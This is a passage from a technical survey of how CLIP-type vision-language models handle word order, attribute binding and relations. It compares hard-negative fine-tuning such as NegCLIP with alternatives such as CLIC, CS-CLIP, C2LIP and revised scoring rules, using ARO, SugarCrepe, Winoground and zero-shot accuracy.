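NegCLIP learned nothing about left and right, which make up 15,482 of the 23,937 tests. Even if it had passed every other test, its accuracy over all of them would have been

$$\frac{15{,}482 \times 0.50 + 8{,}455}{23{,}937} \approx 0.68$$

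NegCLIP's 81% is an average that gives rare relations the same weight as common ones. This can be a reasonable way to score a benchmark, but the share of test items NegCLIP passes must be lower. On the 13 spatial relations together, the unweighted averages are 66% for NegCLIP and 56% for CLIP, but weighting each relation by its number of tests gives 55% and 50%.

NegCLIP's scores on opposite relations in the table suggest that it learned a preference for which object is named first. It scored 75% on "in front of" and 29% on "behind", which add up to 104%. For "above" and "below", the sum is 106%. A model would get sums near 100% if it ignored the preposition and always preferred to name the same one of the two objects first, such as the one in the foreground. It would be right when the correct caption is "the dog is in front of the tree" and wrong when it is "the tree is behind the dog".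 This is only a rough check because the object pairs differ between relations. The control already scored 70% on "in front of" and 34% on "behind", so most of the split seems to come from fine-tuning on COCO and not from the swapped captions. COCO's captions may tend to name the foreground object first.

NegCLIP did best where the swapped caption is nonsense. It scored 99% on "wearing", 98% on "riding" and 100% on "eating", but it may have been able to pick the right caption for these without the photograph. On "watching", where both orders often make sense, it scored 55%, though on only 22 tests.

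### Rewordings that are still true

In NegCLIP's training, every rearranged caption is false, so nothing teaches the model that "a cat and a dog" fits an image as well as "a dog and a cat". *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) introduced the term "hard positive" for a caption that differs from the original about as much as a hard negative does but is still true of the image. Its evaluation set contains both hard positives and hard negatives. The researchers concluded that the behaviour of models fine-tuned on hard negatives casts doubt on whether they understand the concepts at all.

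In the earlier test, moving the largest object to the end of a true caption hurt NegCLIP more than CLIP, which is consistent with this.

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) gives the fullest comparison. It tests fine-tuned versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 on SugarCrepe and on SugarCrepe++, which adds a second, reworded true caption. The table shows the results for swaps, along with the Group score on Winoground and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, all in per cent. DAC-LLM was trained on detailed machine-written captions and false versions of them. TripletCLIP was trained on false captions written by a language model, each paired with a generated image that matches it. CLIC is the paper's own method.

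| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | SugarCrepe++, text only | Winoground | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| CLIP | 62.7 | 45.7 | 25.9 | 8.7 | 63.3 |
| NegCLIP | 76.5 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 8.0 | 60.9 |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 4.7 | 51.1 |
| TripletCLIP | 69.6 | 43.4 | 33.2 | 8.2 | 54.8 |
| CLIC, trained on COCO | 69.3 | 52.9 | 47.2 | 10.0 | 62.7 |
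| CLIC, trained on RedCaps | 72.6 | 61.5 | 23.1 | 10.7 | 62.3 |

DAC-LLM is the clearest example of a model that learned to detect changes in wording without learning which changes matter. It beat CLIP by 12 points on SugarCrepe's swaps, but when a second true caption also had to outscore the false one, it fell 13 points behind CLIP and scored below chance. NegCLIP gained about 11 points on SugarCrepe++, so it has not simply learned to reject every rewording. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the data, though, since NegCLIP trained on COCO and both benchmarks take their images and captions from COCO, as Peleg and colleagues point out.

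Winoground is a harder test of this fine-tuning than ARO, because a model that prefers the same caption for both images fails it. NegCLIP had a Group score of 8.0% and a Text score of 30.2%, compared with 8.7% and 31.2% for CLIP. So despite its large gains on ARO, NegCLIP was no better than CLIP at matching two captions to two photographs. Not all of Winoground's cases are about word order, though, so training on swapped captions could not have helped with every one.

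### CLIC's multiple true captions

CLIC is meant to teach CLIP both that some rewordings change a caption's meaning and that others don't. Its training joins two unrelated photographs side by side into one image and pairs that image with five captions. The first caption joins the first sentence of each photograph's description, and the second has the same two sentences in reverse order. The third and fourth combine other sentences from the descriptions. The fifth is false because it swaps a word from one sentence with a word of the same type from the other. If one photograph shows a red bus and the other a white cat, the false caption might describe a white bus and a red cat.

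The loss has three parts. CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss covers the four true captions, and a second term compares each of them with the false caption. Peleg and colleagues kept this term separate so that the many easy wrong captions in the batch would not outweigh it. A third term pulls the embeddings of the two sentence orders together. Every second training step is ordinary CLIP training on single images.

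When Peleg and colleagues added the parts one at a time, the false caption alone improved scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. Adding the extra true captions and the third term then raised SugarCrepe++ scores considerably and lowered SugarCrepe scores slightly. This is good evidence that hard negatives alone mostly teach a model to spot changed words.

The version of CLIC trained on RedCaps, a collection of web images, passed 61.5% of the swaps with the image but only 23.1% without it, where CLIP passed 25.9%. Its text encoder therefore still tends to place a swapped caption closer to the original than it places a true paraphrase. The model scores better than CLIP with images because it has learned to lower the swapped caption's similarity to the image.

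The method also improved CLIPS, a larger and stronger CLIP-type model trained partly on synthetic captions. Its accuracy on SugarCrepe++'s swaps rose from 60.6% to 75.1%, and its Winoground Group score rose from 12.5% to 15.2%, which is still below chance.

### The cost in zero-shot ability

In the original results, NegCLIP's ImageNet accuracy seemed to fall only slightly, from 75% to 72%. Those figures probably come from classifiers trained on the embeddings, because this CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy is about 63%. NegCLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 60.9% in tests by Peleg and colleagues and 55.7% in tests by Pham and colleagues. Neither paper explains the difference, which may come from different versions of the model. DAC-LLM lost 12 points of ImageNet accuracy, and TripletCLIP lost more than 8.

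*Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2024) introduced FSC-CLIP, a model designed to reduce this damage. It adds a hard-negative loss on local parts of the image and text to the usual one on whole captions, and a regularisation step limits how strongly the negatives can distort the model. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026), FSC-CLIP averaged 61.2% over a range of classification datasets, compared with 63.6% for CLIP and 58.2% for NegCLIP. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without negatives averaged 62.0%, so most of NegCLIP's loss comes from the hard negatives and a smaller part from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

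### Half-true captions

Kargi and colleagues tested a different kind of false caption. They took a short true description, such as "a log", and added one plausible but wrong detail to make a half-truth, such as "a log and zebras". The longer text should score lower, since part of it is false. The table gives the percentage of 509 COCO comparisons in which it scored lower, with separate figures for a wrong object or attribute and for a wrong relation. The last column is the average zero-shot accuracy.

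| Model | All half-truths | Wrong object or attribute | Wrong relation | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.0 | 40.2 | 27.8 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuned without negatives | 43.8 | 62.6 | 25.1 | 62.0 |
| NegCLIP | 53.8 | 62.2 | 45.5 | 58.2 |
| FSC-CLIP | 61.3 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 61.2 |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 59.9 |

Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP mostly preferred the half-truth, and NegCLIP still did so when the false detail was a relation. The test only partly concerns word order, because the wrong relations include changed prepositions and replaced objects as well as exchanged roles. Still, it shows that NegCLIP's training on swaps carried over poorly to another kind of relation error.

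Kargi and colleagues propose CS-CLIP as a remedy. A language model splits each training caption into small units, such as "brown horse" and "horse near barn", and writes a false version of each, such as "white horse" and "horse inside barn". CS-CLIP is trained to score each true unit as a better match for the image than its false version, in addition to NegCLIP's loss on whole captions. The scoring at test time is unchanged.

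CS-CLIP's 79.2% on relations has the same weakness as NegCLIP's order scores, because the same language model wrote both the false training units and the false details in this test. CS-CLIP's accuracy on relations fell to 63.4% when another language model wrote the test items, and to 63.2% on photographs from a different collection, CC3M. FSC-CLIP, which had trained on CC3M, scored slightly higher overall on that collection than CS-CLIP, with 67.5% against 66.2%. CS-CLIP still beat plain CLIP by about 30 points or more on every version of the test.

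A model could also pass this test by always scoring the shorter text higher. To check for this, Kargi and colleagues extended each short description with either a true detail or a false one, and measured how often the true extension scored above the short description and the false one below it. CS-CLIP's scores followed this order in 58.2% of COCO cases, so a bias toward short captions can't explain its results.

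On 16 established benchmarks, CS-CLIP chose the right caption 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 52.0% for CLIP and 55.3% for NegCLIP. The gain was much smaller on benchmarks with paired images. CS-CLIP, which uses more elaborate training, had an average Group score of 27.8% on these, compared with 27.2% for CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning on COCO. NegCLIP, which adds swapped captions to the training, scored lower than both, at 25.7%.

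### Training without hard negatives

In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham and colleagues trace the problem to long captions, whose words alone usually single out one image in a batch. With a short phrase such as "a red couch", the model may have to check that the couch itself is red, because many pictures contain a couch and something red.

Their model, C2LIP, is a version of SigLIP that they fine-tuned on three million images with short machine-written captions. A parser extracts the noun phrases, and one additional loss matches each phrase to its image. Another uses the phrase to pick out the relevant patches of the image before the encoder condenses them into one vector, and matches the phrase to those. Neither loss involves a false caption made for the purpose. As a control, Pham and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP on the same data with its ordinary loss. The results, in per cent, were:

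| Test | SigLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | C2LIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, objects swapped | 60.0 | 65.3 | 67.3 |
| SugarCrepe, attributes swapped | 71.5 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| SugarCrepe++, swaps | 48.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 |
| COCO, Recall@5 | 78.9 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 76.1 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

C2LIP helped more with attributes than with roles. On swapped objects, it beat the control by 2 points, which is about five of the 245 test pairs. The difference fits the design, because a noun phrase like "a red couch" contains an attribute but no relation between two things. Pham and colleagues attribute C2LIP's drop on ImageNet partly to the narrower training data. The control trained on the same data and dropped only 0.2 points, so most of C2LIP's drop must come from the new objectives.

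C2LIP is some evidence that CLIP-type models can learn binding without artificial negatives. Gurung and colleagues similarly found, on synthetic digits, that a model learns binding from ordinary image-caption pairs when the captions require it.

### More negatives with a frozen image encoder

Hard negatives can also make retrieval worse. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*, Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues (2026) froze BLIP's image encoder and fine-tuned only its text encoder on 500,000 images. The hard negatives were false captions that another model wrote in the style of the true ones, not rearrangements of them. On Flickr30k, BLIP's Recall@1 for finding the right caption was 52.1% when trained with one true caption and no negatives, 25.0% with one negative per image, and 19.5% with five. On ShareGPT4V, a set of long descriptions, recall fell from 11.9% with one negative to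 2.3% with five.

Two other configurations give a cleaner comparison because they use the same two true captions per image and differ only in that one adds a hard negative. Adding it lowered recall on Flickr30k from 54.5% to 50.8%, and on the long DOCCI descriptions from 33.7% to 23.0%. Recall for finding the right image from a DOCCI description fell much less, from 30.5% to 28.7%. This difference would be expected if the text encoder had learned to favour some captions regardless of the image, because such a preference disturbs the ranking of captions for an image but not the ranking of images for a caption.

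Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest that the frozen image encoder is the cause, because the text encoder learns distinctions that the image embeddings cannot support. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Peleg and colleagues also froze the image encoder, and CLIC improved both retrieval and scores on SugarCrepe++. They found that training only the text encoder worked better than training the whole model. Kargi and colleagues found the opposite for CS-CLIP, whose accuracy on false relations was 79.2% with both encoders trained, 50.6% with only the text encoder and 47.1% with only the image encoder. CLIC differs from the BLIP experiment in several ways that could matter, including its separate loss for the false caption and its ordinary training in every second step. Ghazanfari and colleagues also measured only retrieval, so their results don't show whether BLIP became better at telling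 true captions from false ones.

### Changing the scoring rule instead

Some methods leave both encoders unchanged and replace the single dot product with a comparison of individual words and image patches. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. It shifts the vector of each object towards its own attribute and away from the others in the caption, then scores each word by its average similarity to the five patches that match it best. On CLIP ViT-B/16, this raised accuracy on ARO's attributes from 61.9% to 67.1% and left SugarCrepe's swapped attributes unchanged at 64.9%. On FG-CLIP, which had already learned to match phrases to regions of an image, it raised ARO attribute accuracy from 64.7% to 84.5%, so the method helps mainly when the patches carry the right information. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer with about 520,000 parameters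 on a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. The scorer limits the total matching weight of each word and each patch, so words that match the same patch must share its weight. Accuracy on ARO's relations rose from 53.8% to 57.2%, and the number of What's Up pairs with both images correct rose from 4 to 17 out of 410. *Flow-CLIP* (October 2026) averaged 84.0% on the four ARO tasks with a frozen encoder, and beat FSC-CLIP on attributes and relations but not on the two caption-order tasks. All three methods need the patch vectors of every image at search time, so they lose some of the speed that makes dual encoders useful.
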